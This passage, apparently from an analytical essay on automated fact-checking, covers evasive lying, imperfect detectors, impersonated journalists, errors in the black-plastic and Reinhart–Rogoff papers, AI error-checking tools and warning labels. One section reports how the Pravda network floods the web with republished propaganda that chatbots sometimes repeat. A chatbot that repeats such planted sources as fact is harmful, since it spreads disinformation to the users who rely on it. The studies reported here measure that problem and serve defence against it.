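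In the example, suppose 60 of every 100 people of each type never mention qualifications, whatever they have. The silent group then contains 60 specialists and 60 partly trained people for every 100 untrained ones. Its average is (60 × 90 + 60 × 45 + 100 × 15) / 220, or about 44. An untrained person who stays silent therefore gets about 44 instead of 15, even from readers who have made no mistake. A platform could reduce this advantage by asking everyone who gives medical advice whether they hold a licence, so that fewer people are silent by accident.

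### Evading instead of lying

A penalty for false statements may push people towards evasion. Khalmetski and colleagues tested this in an experiment where one player had information that another player needed, and could profit by misleading them. In some versions, the informed player could only tell the truth or lie. In others, they could also pretend not to know, which was believable because some players really didn't know.

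In one experiment, a fine for lying made players more truthful when they could only tell the truth or lie, but had no effect on how often they told the truth when they could also claim ignorance. Players largely replaced direct lies with evasive ones, which the fine didn't cover. According to the model behind the experiment, this happens only if evasion feels much less bad than lying directly, and people in a follow-up survey did judge direct lies to be more serious.

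*Deceptive Communication* describes another experiment with a similar result. Players preferred evasion to direct lies, especially when they could evade by telling part of the truth.

An automated check of licence numbers resembles the fine in the laboratory experiments, because it penalises an invented "licence number 483920" but not "years of clinical experience". The experiments suggest that some people who would have invented a number will use the vague phrase instead, and that they may feel better about it. The check still helps if fewer readers believe the vague phrase than would have believed the number. The experiments can't show how many people would switch online, because the fine was certain and the players were strangers in a short game.

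Some theory predicts that small penalties can work. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who faces one cost for saying something false and a separate cost for leaving the audience with a false belief. In this model, communication becomes fully revealing as the cost of lying approaches zero, even if the language is imprecise, but full revelation is impossible when that cost is exactly zero. The result assumes that the audience correctly works out what each kind of sender would say, and Jin and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that ordinary readers do this.

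### Lies that a checker catches only sometimes

Real checkers miss many lies, and a deceiver who knows this can make up for the ones they catch. *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) models a sender whose false statements are flagged with a known probability. The sender wants the audience to take the same action whatever the truth is, while the audience wants to act on the truth.

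Suppose a company sells 300 different remedies, of which 100 work and 200 don't. Customers can't tell which are which, and they buy a remedy only if it has at least a 50% chance of working. With no checker, the company does best by claiming that all 100 good remedies and 100 of the bad ones work. Half its claims are then true, which is just enough for customers to keep buying.

Now a checker flags 20% of the false claims. If the company changed nothing, 80 false claims would remain unflagged alongside the 100 true ones, and an unflagged claim would have a 56% chance of being true. That is more than customers require, so the company can lie more. It makes 125 false claims, of which the checker flags 25, leaving 100 unflagged, as before.

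| Chance that a lie gets a flag | False claims made | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 100 |

Customers buy the same number of useless remedies in all three rows. At 50%, though, the company already claims that every bad remedy works and has no more lies of this kind to add. Only above that point does a better checker help customers. In general, the threshold is

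q = 1 − μ(1 − t) / (t(1 − μ))

where μ is the share of remedies that work and t is the lowest chance of success that customers accept. Here μ is 1/3 and t is 1/2, which gives a threshold of 1/2.

Above the threshold, the model predicts that the company will start to claim falsely that some of its good remedies don't work, because customers who see that lie flagged will infer that the remedy works.

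In the table, the number of flags rises from 0 to 100 while customers gain nothing, so a platform can't judge a checker by how many lies it flags. But the model assumes that the company commits to a policy in advance and that customers know it. It also assumes that a flag does the company no harm beyond the lost sale. A deceiver who could also lose an account or a reputation has more reason to be honest.

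Other assumptions lead to more hopeful results. In a 2018 model by Wioletta Dziuda and Christian Salas, the sender can't commit to a policy and says whatever benefits them most at the time. Min and Ederer report that imperfect detection reduces lying in that setting. In *Lies and consequences* (2019), Balbuzanov assumes that the sender and the audience want partly the same thing, and finds that complete honesty is then possible even if the checker catches fewer than half of all lies.

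An anonymous seller who posts once probably resembles the sender in Dziuda and Salas's model. A business with thousands of posts and returning customers is closer to the sender in Min and Ederer's, because its customers can learn from experience how often its claims are true. Min and Ederer also examine senders who keep to their policy only some of the time, and find that better detection can leave the audience worse off.

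### Fake Caroline

A deceiver who borrows someone else's true record doesn't have to stay silent, and can offer plenty of checkable details that are all correct. On 19 June 2026, the news section of the journal *Science* published an article about how the heartbeat affects the way the brain processes information, under the byline of Caroline Williams, a British science journalist. Williams hadn't written it. An impostor had used her name and her published articles to sell the story to *Science*, which paid for it.

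A lookup would have found no problem with the author, because Williams has a long record of writing on such subjects. Checking the article would probably not have helped either, since Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* (2026) describes the published piece as accurate.

Two of the quotes were a partial exception. Cutts (2026), in *A scammer impersonated a science journalist. It worked*, reports that the impostor had recycled them from other writers' stories, so a search for their wording might have found the originals. A match would have been grounds to suspect plagiarism, but it wouldn't have shown that somebody else was using Williams's name, and the quotes may have been genuine.

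The fraud came to light through people who knew Williams. On 24 August the impostor offered *Nature* a story on mental illness and the sense of the body's internal state. The pitch was plausible but vague, with no links to the studies it mentioned and no researchers' names. Even so, two experienced editors became suspicious only after several rounds of emails, though one of them knew Williams personally. Brendan Maher, the features editor, then warned her.

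Williams posted screenshots of the impostor's messages on LinkedIn, where an editor at *Science* saw them. *Science* removed the article on 16 September, almost three months after publication. Its editors, like the scientists quoted in the piece, had dealt with the impostor only by email. Some of the emails went to scientists Williams had known for years. One of these scientists found the tone confusing but apparently still believed Williams had written it.

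*2-Factor Authorification* (Brookshire, 2026) explains why editors could miss the signs. They get hundreds of emails a day and are relieved to see a name they know, and a new address isn't unusual. When a trusted writer hands in a sloppy draft, a kind editor assumes the writer had a bad day and fixes it. The borrowed record passed a check and also made editors more forgiving of everything else, which an invented journalist couldn't have counted on.

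The impostor's motive is unknown. *Science* pays freelance writers about a dollar a word, and Cutts points out that selling the story took weeks of emails with editors. Brookshire suggests the pay could be worthwhile for someone who lives where a dollar buys more and uses AI to produce many such articles. Pangram, the AI detector that Press Gazette used on the fake experts, classified the *Nature* pitch as AI-generated.

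The case also shows the risk of concluding too much from one false claim. The byline was a deliberate lie about something important, but the article under it was accurate.

### Proving that a record belongs to someone

A lookup can show that a record exists and that a claim matches it. To catch an impostor, the checker also has to confirm that the person making the claim is the person in the record, a step computer security specialists call authentication.

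Details in the record can't prove ownership, because anyone can read them. Williams's name and articles are public, and so are the licence numbers in a medical register. Proof requires something an impostor doesn't have, such as control of the phone number or social media account that the real person has used for years. The checker also has to find that number or account independently, because an editor who replies to an impostor's email to ask whether it's genuine will get the impostor's answer.

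Medical registers generally leave this step out. A licensing board could provide the missing proof by sending a code to each doctor's address on file and letting platforms ask for it. The board would then have to handle lost access and outdated addresses, which is much more work than publishing a list.

Without this step, a warning can implicate the wrong person. Williams told Columbia Journalism Review that she has no idea how many editors now have her on a mental list of people to avoid. A program that recorded failed checks by name would have the same effect, because it would count the false article against the real journalist.

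### What editors do now, and the cost to newcomers

Impostors have targeted others besides Williams. In *I’ve been emailing obscure academics seeking radio interviews. Except I haven’t*, the Irish broadcaster Moncrieff (2026) describes an impostor who used Moncrieff's name to approach academics. The science journalist Linda Geddes investigated someone who was using her name. According to Looi (2026), in *The age of impersonators and AI*, her investigation suggests that a few people, or even just one, may be behind the cases in science journalism.

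Looi, an editor and journalism teacher, heard at a conference that *Science* now requires a video call with every journalist. Looi's team plans to confirm writers' identities through a channel besides email, such as LinkedIn, WhatsApp or Signal, whichever suits the writer. In Looi's informal LinkedIn poll, direct messages were slightly ahead of video calls, though only nine people had voted.

Some editors have considered asking callers to touch their faces, which can disrupt face-swapping AI filters. Several people told Looi that the newest filters already pass this test. Expert networks, which connect investors with specialists for paid conversations, encounter similar impostors. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reports that the networks are adding identity checks and questions meant to expose AI avatars.

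Conversation can test knowledge as well as identity. Editors at *Undark*, a science magazine, received an elaborate pitch about a US programme that drafted men with low IQ scores for the Vietnam War. The writer avoided a video meeting but eventually agreed to a voice call. She was a young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan. She didn't know the material in her pitch. Nothing suggests that she had borrowed anyone's name, so she might have passed a check of her identity alone.

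These checks take time, and Looi expects them to make editors less willing to try new writers. Maher told Columbia Journalism Review, "I have to be mistrustful of anyone new who approaches me." An established journalist can easily reassure an editor through an old account or a mutual acquaintance. A newcomer has neither, and an editor who makes a video call can confirm only that someone with that face wants to write, because there is no earlier picture to compare it with.

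Impostors gain most from names that editors already trust, yet editors respond by distrusting names they don't know, so the burden falls mainly on people nobody would bother to impersonate. A short paid trial assignment and a call about the subject would test newcomers more fairly than a demand for past work, which an impostor can supply by borrowing a name. Many publications lack the money or time for either.

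### Arranging for a source to exist

A program that checks a claim against the open web depends on pages that anyone can publish, so a deceiver can try to pass the check by having other pages repeat the lie. The seven invented journalists' published articles supported their false identities in this way, and networks of websites can do the same for false factual claims on a much larger scale.

The best-known example is the Pravda network, which is unrelated to the Soviet newspaper of the same name. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference, exposed it in February 2024. The sites look like local news outlets in many languages but mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Russian social media channels. They attract few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million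 articles a year, and suggested that it might be aimed at search engines and language models. The network's purpose is hard to prove from the outside, because automated republishing is cheap enough to continue without any such plan.

Chatbots sometimes repeat the network's material. In March 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33% of their answers, and 56 of the 450 answers linked to the network's articles. In August 2025 Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a much lower rate in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. Of 416 answers from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed or unverified.

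Much of the difference between the two rates probably comes from the questions. Some of NewsGuard's questions assumed the false story was true, and others asked the chatbot to write an article promoting it. Alyukov and colleagues found that chatbots referred to the network mainly on narrow topics with few reliable pages, and concluded that this shortage explained the references better than successful manipulation did. Their rate is closer to what an ordinary user would see, though it comes from only 13 questions.

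In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, published a test of four chatbots with 300 questions about the war in Ukraine. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state. The share was just over 10% for neutral questions and about a quarter for questions worded to elicit a pro-Russian answer. These sources included official state media as well as disguised sites, and an answer can cite a source without endorsing it. All three tests used models that companies have since replaced, so the rates for today's chatbots may be quite different.

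In an open-web check, planted pages have the most influence where few other pages exist, which is also where a checker most needs evidence. A checker will find thousands of reliable pages on whether a famous politician has died, but may find only the planted ones when the claim is about a minor official in a small town.

Counting the pages that support a claim makes a checker easier to deceive, because many of them may be copies of one article. Suppose websites of a certain kind are wrong about one story in five. If two of them investigate a story independently, both will be wrong only one time in 25. If ten of them copy the same article, all ten will be wrong one time in five, the same as for a single site. A checker therefore has to work out where a claim first appeared and whether anyone else has investigated it.

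A system could instead accept only sources with an established record of accuracy. This would exclude most planted pages, but also a small local outlet that is the only one to report a real event. And an established outlet can still publish a planted story, as several did with articles by the invented journalists.

A licensing register is much harder to influence, because the board controls what goes in and publishing a web page doesn't add a name. Records that accept entries from the public or collect them automatically from other documents, such as the US directory of health-care providers and Google Scholar, lack that protection even if they look official. A checker that treats such a record as proof may confirm a claim with information that came from the person who made it.

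## Why honest errors pass

People who believe what they write usually pass a lookup without preparing for one. Suppose a nurse recommends the herbal drink to diabetics because she read about it in a newspaper. Her licence is in the register, the article exists, and she reports it correctly. If the drink doesn't work, the mistake is in the article or in the study behind it, and a program that counts the newspaper as a reliable source will confirm what she wrote.

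Sincere authors rarely need to invent a licence or a source. Their mistakes are mostly in the substance of what they say, which can't be checked against any register.

### Copied errors, outdated facts and changed minds

In February 2009 an anonymous Wikipedia user added "Wilhelm" to the many first names of Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg, Germany's new economics minister. Journalists at several newspapers made the honest mistake of copying the false name, and Wikipedia then cited a news site as evidence for it. Checking the newspapers against Wikipedia, or the reverse, would have confirmed the error.

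Specialist sources also contain errors. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that AI agents are finding errors in reference databases as well as in decades-old papers. A checker that relies on such a database will confirm claims that repeat the database's errors.

Some honest errors are facts that were once true. The capital of Kazakhstan was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022 and is now called Astana again, but a web search still finds plenty of pages with the old name. A checker can catch this kind of mistake if it uses a current source and compares dates.

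A model that answers from memory may treat a retracted finding as sound if its training data doesn't mention the retraction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about a third of 38,422 retracted papers are in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models. For 79% of a sample of 145 retracted papers, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

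A lookup does much better here. Of 397 retracted papers in the catalogue OpenAlex, 392 were marked as retracted. Even so, 212 of the 397 were cited at least once by a work published a year or more after the retraction. Some of those works may cite the paper to criticise it, but others probably repeat a retracted finding that a lookup could have caught.

Even a perfect search would confirm a mistake that experts haven't yet recognized. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergies shouldn't eat peanuts before age three. A trial published in 2015 found that introducing peanuts early cut peanut allergy in high-risk children by about four fifths, and American guidelines now recommend it. A doctor who repeated the old advice in 2001 had the best available authority for it, and a checker would have been more likely to flag someone who said the opposite.

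In a calculation error, the author starts with correct figures and gets a wrong result. A lookup confirms the starting figures, but if the result is new, there is no record to compare it with. Two well-known papers contained such errors, which spread widely.

### Flame retardants in black plastic

*From e-waste to living space*, a study of black plastic household products by Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, appeared in the journal *Chemosphere* in September 2024. Two of the researchers work for Toxic-Free Future, an American organisation that campaigns against hazardous chemicals, and the third works at a university in Amsterdam. They suspected recycled electronics were bringing flame retardants into spatulas and toys. They estimated that someone who cooks with contaminated utensils takes in 34,700 nanograms of the restricted flame retardant BDE-209 a day.

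They compared this with the reference dose of the US Environmental Protection Agency, a benchmark for judging daily exposure. It is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, so for an adult who weighs 60 kg the calculation is

7,000 × 60 = 420,000 nanograms a day

The paper gave 42,000. The estimated intake therefore seemed to be 83% of the reference dose when it was really 8%.

According to The Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort that the mistake inspired, news organisations around the world reported the danger and many people threw out their black utensils. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in December that Joe Schwarcz, a chemist who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, found the error. Liu and colleagues corrected the figure in *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2024) and said the error didn't affect their overall conclusion.

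The researchers also misread the formula they used to estimate how much BDE-209 gets into hot cooking oil, which came from a 2018 paper by Kuang and colleagues. A second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2025) lowered the estimated daily intake from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms, which it describes as a worst case. That is about 2% of the correct reference dose. Together, the two errors had inflated the estimated exposure, as a share of the reference dose, about 44-fold.

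The researchers defend their work by saying that they set out to learn whether the products contained flame retardants, and that the measurements still show some did. That is a fair defence of the chemistry, but many readers cared about the risk to their health, and for them the comparison with the reference dose was the main finding.

### Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply when public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. They found average growth of −0.1% a year above that level in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009, compared with about 3% or more at lower levels of debt. A 2013 budget plan that passed the US House of Representatives cited the paper as its only evidence on how high debt affects growth.

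Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, recalculated the average and got 2.2%. The original figure came from seven countries, each of which counted equally. In the order Greece, Ireland, Italy, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, the calculation was

(2.9 + 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.7 − 7.9 + 2.4 − 2.0) / 7 = −0.07

which rounds to −0.1. New Zealand's figure describes a single year, 1951, yet it had as much influence as Britain's average over 19 years. It was also a copying error, since the correct value was −7.6.

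The famous mistake was a spreadsheet formula that averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49. This left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark, but only Belgium's absence changed the high-debt result. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90%, and the paper's data already lacked the high-debt years of Australia and Canada. Adding Belgium's 2.6% and correcting New Zealand's figure brings the average to 0.3%.

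Most of the remaining gap comes from two choices by Herndon and colleagues. They restored years that the paper had left out for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and they gave every year equal weight, so a country with 19 years of high debt counted 19 times as much as a country with one. The second choice is debatable, so although a program could prove the paper's formula wrong, it could not do the same for the weighting. Herndon and colleagues concede that 19 years in one country may not provide 19 times as much information as a single year, because growth in one year is related to growth in the next.

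Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, kept failing to reproduce Reinhart and Rogoff's published result. Robert Pollin, one of the two professors who became his co-authors, at first assumed that Herndon must be wrong, according to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013). Herndon could see the errors only when Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet in April 2013.

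### What each check would have found on the first day

| Check | Black plastic | Public debt |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Real researchers at real institutions | Two eminent economists |
| References | Passes, because the key sources exist | Passes, for the same reason |
| Web search | Confirms 7,000 nanograms per kilogram, but has no earlier source for the paper's own estimate | Finds no independent test of the −0.1% |
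| Recalculation | Finds the missing zero but not the misread formula | Impossible without the unpublished spreadsheet |

A checker that searched the web and counted media features on Reinhart and Rogoff's research would have given the wrong number a higher confidence score as coverage grew. By April 2013, their website listed 76 prominent features.

Even without the spreadsheet, software might have found one warning sign in the debt paper. A chart showed growth of about 3.4% for countries with debt between 60% and 90% of GDP, while an appendix gave 2.8%. Comparing the two would have revealed the inconsistency, but not the spreadsheet error at row 44.

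The misread formula was harder to find than the missing zero. A checker would have had to open the 2018 paper, understand its formula and notice that the new study used it differently. A reference check would only have shown that the 2018 paper existed.

### Checks that recalculate

Some programs need no outside record because they check whether the numbers in a paper are consistent with each other. Statcheck, a free tool by Michèle Nuijten and Sacha Epskamp, does this for p-values in psychology. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or lower.

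Papers print the p-value next to the numbers that determine it, for example "t(28) = 1.70, p = .05". Here 1.70 is the test statistic and 28 reflects the sample size. Statcheck calculates a p-value of 0.10 from these two numbers, so it reports an inconsistency that could change the paper's conclusion. But 0.05 is correct if the authors tested for an effect in one direction only. Statcheck searches the text for terms such as "one-tailed", but it can still flag a correct result if the authors forgot to mention that the test was one-tailed.

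In 2016 Nuijten and colleagues published a check of more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half the papers they checked had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that might have affected a conclusion.

The GRIM test, which Nick Brown and James Heathers published in 2017, checks whether a reported average is possible, using only the average and the number of people it was calculated from. Suppose 23 people rate a product with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper gives their average as 3.45. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 79 gives an average of 3.43 and a total of 80 gives 3.48, so no set of ratings can produce 3.45.

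The test can't catch errors in averages of 100 or more whole-number ratings, because some total will fit any average with two decimal places. It also gives a false alarm if the tester misunderstands the data. If each of the 23 people answered three questions, there were 69 answers, and a total of 238 gives an average of 3.449, which rounds to 3.45, so the paper would be correct.

Brown and Heathers found at least one apparently impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology articles to which they could apply the test. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, each of which confirmed at least one error.

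Neither test would have caught the missing zero in the black plastic paper. To catch it, a program would have to interpret the text well enough to identify the reference dose as a per-kilogram figure and the next number as a person's weight.

### Language models that look for errors in papers

Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have spotted the missing zero in seconds, according to Nature's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025). They already knew the paper contained an error, so their test didn't show how many false alarms the model would raise on other papers. The Black Spatula Project began testing models on other papers and had analysed about 500 by March 2025. heise online's *No more calculation errors?* put the cost at 15 cents to several dollars per paper and the false alarm rate at about 10%.

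Three later studies measured these systems in more detail. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers, with a second pass to remove false alarms. They checked 316 of its flags by hand. To measure what it missed, they added 90 errors to copies of their own papers.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors that scientists actually made. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues used 29 of these errors, all in equations and proofs, in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026). Their tool, PAT, divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones and combines the results.

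Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran up to twelve systems on them. They also ran the systems on clean copies to count false alarms. One system was their own, Skepthical, which runs calculations in code and opens cited papers.

| System | Errors found | Share of flags that were false |
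|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 checker (Bianchi) | 60% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one pass (Jayaram) | 55% | Not reported |
| PAT (Jayaram) | 90% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions (Zubeldia) | 61% astrophysics, 81% machine learning | 3% and 13% |
| Skepthical (Zubeldia) | 71% astrophysics, 77% machine learning | 3% and 4% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. SPOT contains mistakes serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, while the inserted errors included typos. The false-alarm rates are also defined differently, since Zubeldia and colleagues counted only clearly false flags and left out ambiguous ones.

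A model that is good at finding mistakes may still miss them if nobody asks it to look for them. Gemini 3.1 Pro found only 12% of the errors in astrophysics when Zubeldia and colleagues asked in one sentence for a referee's report. Detailed instructions raised this to 37%. The model found 55% when Jayaram and colleagues asked for an error report, though some of the gap between 12% and 55% must come from the different errors in the two studies.

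The results by type of error fit the black plastic case well. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors from the text alone and 91% when it could write and run code. Such a system would probably catch a missing zero. Misrepresented sources, which resemble the misread formula, were much harder to find. Skepthical found 47% of them in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 27%.

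Flags on mathematics were the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags on general problems such as contradictions in the text. Zubeldia and colleagues used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge the mathematics flags, so the module's mistakes could have affected these rates.

Jayaram and colleagues have no false-alarm rate for the 29 errors, but they asked authors about an earlier version of PAT, which had reviewed more than 4,700 conference submissions. Of those who answered, 56% at one conference and 65% at the other said the feedback was mostly or entirely factual. Over 90% still found it mostly or very helpful. Authors can tolerate many wrong comments in private if a correct one saves a proof, but the same wrong comments would do more harm as public flags.

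### A flag that almost every paper would get

The GPT-5 checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the 2,500 papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. Most were minor, such as a wrong cross-reference or a typo in a formula. If 17% of these flags are false, a typical paper would get about four correct flags and one false one.

Readers could infer almost nothing about an author from a warning that a paper "contains errors", because nearly every author would get one. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A useful warning must specify which number is wrong and whether the conclusion depends on it. The second judgement is less certain. Of 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker rated 76 as potentially serious and the human reviewers rated 86, but they agreed on only 62.

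*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) shows that a bare verdict can carry little information. Three smaller models judged whether articles from eight journals had "clear errors". One flagged almost every article, and another flagged more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal. Some of the flags may have been correct, since small mistakes are common, but they couldn't help anyone decide which articles to retract.

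### When honest people get flagged

A doctor who mistypes a digit of their licence number can look like an impostor. A search by name can often prevent this, but it doesn't help if the platform's copy of the register is out of date.

In Pennsylvania, medical doctors' licences expire on 31 December of every even-numbered year. If a platform copied the register in early December and still used that copy on 1 January, it would treat the licence of every doctor who had renewed in between as expired, even though none of them had written anything false. The platform could avoid this by searching the live register before it flags anyone, and by showing the date of the record it used.

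Authors of scientific papers face a similar problem with catalogues. The checking program in *sciwrite-lint* (2026) found 67 of the 68 broken citations and cross-references its developers had planted in real papers, with no false alarms. But when they ran the full program on 27 papers and used a language model to assess 379 of its most prominent findings, 60% were rated false, 14% true and the rest uncertain. The false alarms came mainly from references without a permanent identifier, which the program had to search for by title. Even a careful author would get more of them by citing older books or small journals.

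Publishing a program's results automatically can cause trouble even when the program is accurate. In 2016 Chris Hartgerink, a researcher at Tilburg University, ran statcheck on about 50,000 psychology papers and posted the reports on PubPeer, where scientists comment on published work. The German Psychological Society objected that false alarms could damage reputations and that authors had no chance to respond first. Supporters could answer that the reports were open to correction and that readers deserve to know about errors in published papers. Both positions are reasonable, and telling authors a few weeks before posting the reports would have addressed most of the objection.

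With language models, some researchers again fear that false positives will harm reputations, according to Academica Group's *How AI tools are being used to identify errors in research papers*. A statistical study doesn't have to name anyone, as Zhao and colleagues showed when they estimated how common invented references have become.

### Whether a tool should judge intent

A mismatch between a claim and the facts doesn't show whether the writer meant to deceive, but other evidence sometimes can. Courts infer intent when they distinguish murder from manslaughter. Internal documents showed that tobacco companies knew smoking caused lung cancer while they disputed it in public.

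Statements made where lying has consequences can also be revealing. In November 2020 Rudy Giuliani, a lawyer for Donald Trump, told reporters that the presidential election was "an absolute fraud". Ten days later, when a federal judge questioned him about one of Trump's lawsuits, he said, "This is not a fraud case." This is weaker evidence than the tobacco documents, since a lawsuit can concern something narrower than a speech, but it suggests that he wouldn't make the accusation where he might have to prove it.

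Establishing intent is useful because readers who know that a source sets out to deceive can discount it without checking every claim. It also matters for fairness, because a company that hides a danger deserves a different response from a scientist who accidentally leaves a zero out of a figure.

Software that compares a post with a record has none of this evidence. It could look for signs of lying in the wording, but these are weak. In 2003 Matthew Newman, James Pennebaker and colleagues used word counts to separate lies from true statements on the same topic and were right 67% of the time. If a program correctly classified 67% of deceptive accounts and 67% of honest ones, and 5% of all accounts were deceptive, an account it flagged would have only about a 10% chance of being deceptive.

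The direction of an error is also weak evidence of dishonesty. Both mistakes in the black plastic paper exaggerated the risk, which suited an organisation that campaigns against these chemicals. But if each error were equally likely to go either way, both would exaggerate the risk one time in four. Honest researchers also have more reason to recheck a number that surprises them than one they expected, so their remaining errors tend to support what they already believed.

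Reinhart and Rogoff faced a similar suspicion because the formula error, the missing years and the weighting all lowered the growth figure. They admitted the spreadsheet error but firmly denied leaving out data selectively, saying their data set still had gaps when they wrote the paper.

Many errors together justify an investigation, but they don't establish the motive. In 2017 Tim van der Zee, Jordan Anaya and Nick Brown used GRIM and similar tests to find about 150 inconsistencies in four papers from the laboratory of Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University. The findings gave Cornell a reason to examine records that no outside program could access. After investigating, the university concluded in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. Wansink denied any intentional misreporting.

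It is better for an automated tool to report only the mismatch, such as "7,000 × 60 is 420,000, but the paper gives 42,000". Anyone can verify that sentence, and it is correct whatever the author intended. If the tool wrongly called the author a liar, it would be spreading a false claim itself.

The main objection to neutral wording is that it treats an impostor as gently as a doctor who made a typing error. It can also mislead. "No current licence found" is literally true of a doctor who renewed after the platform copied the register, but many readers will take it as an accusation. A tool can reduce this risk by giving the date of the record, noting that renewals may be missing, and asking the doctor for the current entry before showing the flag to anyone else.

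## What flags change for readers and deceivers

A flag that reads "no current licence found" helps only if it changes what readers believe about a herbal drink or what its seller does next. Researchers have studied the effects of flags on readers far more than on sellers.

### Warning labels and belief

*Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 people in the United States. Participants saw true and false news posts, either with no labels or with fact-checkers' warnings on a high proportion of the false ones. The warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing of them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so if 40 in 100 people would believe a false headline without a warning, about 29 would believe it with one.

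Warnings worked less well on people who distrust fact-checkers, but they didn't backfire. Among the most distrustful participants, belief fell by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

The experiments tested favourable conditions, because every warning was correct and participants read each headline to answer questions about it. Warnings may also do less against a claim everyone has already heard. Blanchar and Norris (2024), in *Trump, Twitter, and truth judgments*, tested "disputed" tags on Donald Trump's claims about the 2020 election. Biden voters hardly believed the claims with or without a tag. Trump voters who had been sceptical about election fraud believed the claims more when they saw the tags, according to PsyPost's *Disputed tags on election misinformation can backfire among Trump supporters*.

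"Disputed" is also a weak label, because people dispute true claims too. In another experiment, the tag "Rated false" lowered belief more than "Disputed" did.

Most of the evidence from real platforms comes from Community Notes on X. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note cut further growth in reposts by 55.1% for right-leaning posts and 41.8% for left-leaning ones. Earlier notes worked better, and a note on an old post may have drawn new attention to it.

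Other estimates conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) mentions two analyses by the same researchers. One found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 61%, while the other found that they had no effect on engagement. Timing may explain part of the difference. If most people saw a post before its note appeared, the note can sharply slow the post's later spread but barely change the total.

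Readers also trust notes more than flags that give no reason, which is another argument for stating the mismatch in the flag. But notes also lead users to write angrier replies to the post.

### The implied truth effect

Flags also affect unflagged posts. If people know a platform marks falsehoods, they may assume somebody has checked an unmarked post and found it true. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) showed that this inference follows from Bayes' rule and then tested whether people make it.

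Suppose a reader thinks that half of all posts are true and that a checker catches 75% of the false ones. Of 100 posts, 50 would be true and 12.5 would be false but unflagged, so the reader gives an unflagged post an 80% chance of being true (50/62.5). That estimate is right if the checker does catch 75%. If it catches only 5%, 47.5 false posts remain unflagged and the correct figure is about 51%, so the reader trusts unflagged posts too much because he or she overestimates the checker.

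In the first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines in the summer of 2017. A control group saw no labels. In the other group, six of the false headlines carried Facebook's label at the time, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". On a scale from 0 to 1, the label lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187, while the average for unlabeled false headlines rose to 0.229. Both effects are very small, perhaps because many participants overlooked the label.

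In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw a label that was hard to miss, the word "FALSE" in red across the picture, on three quarters of the false headlines. Another group saw those labels and also saw "TRUE" on three quarters of the true headlines.

| Headline | No labels | Only "FALSE" labels | "FALSE" and "TRUE" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
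| False, labelled | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unlabelled | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unlabelled | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, labelled | – | – | 46.0% |

When participants saw only "FALSE" labels, their willingness to share labelled falsehoods fell by 13.7 percentage points, and their willingness to share unlabelled ones rose by 6.4 points. Across true and false headlines, Pennycook and colleagues estimated that the increase for unlabelled headlines (the implied truth effect) was about a third the size of the decrease for labelled ones (the warning effect) in both experiments.

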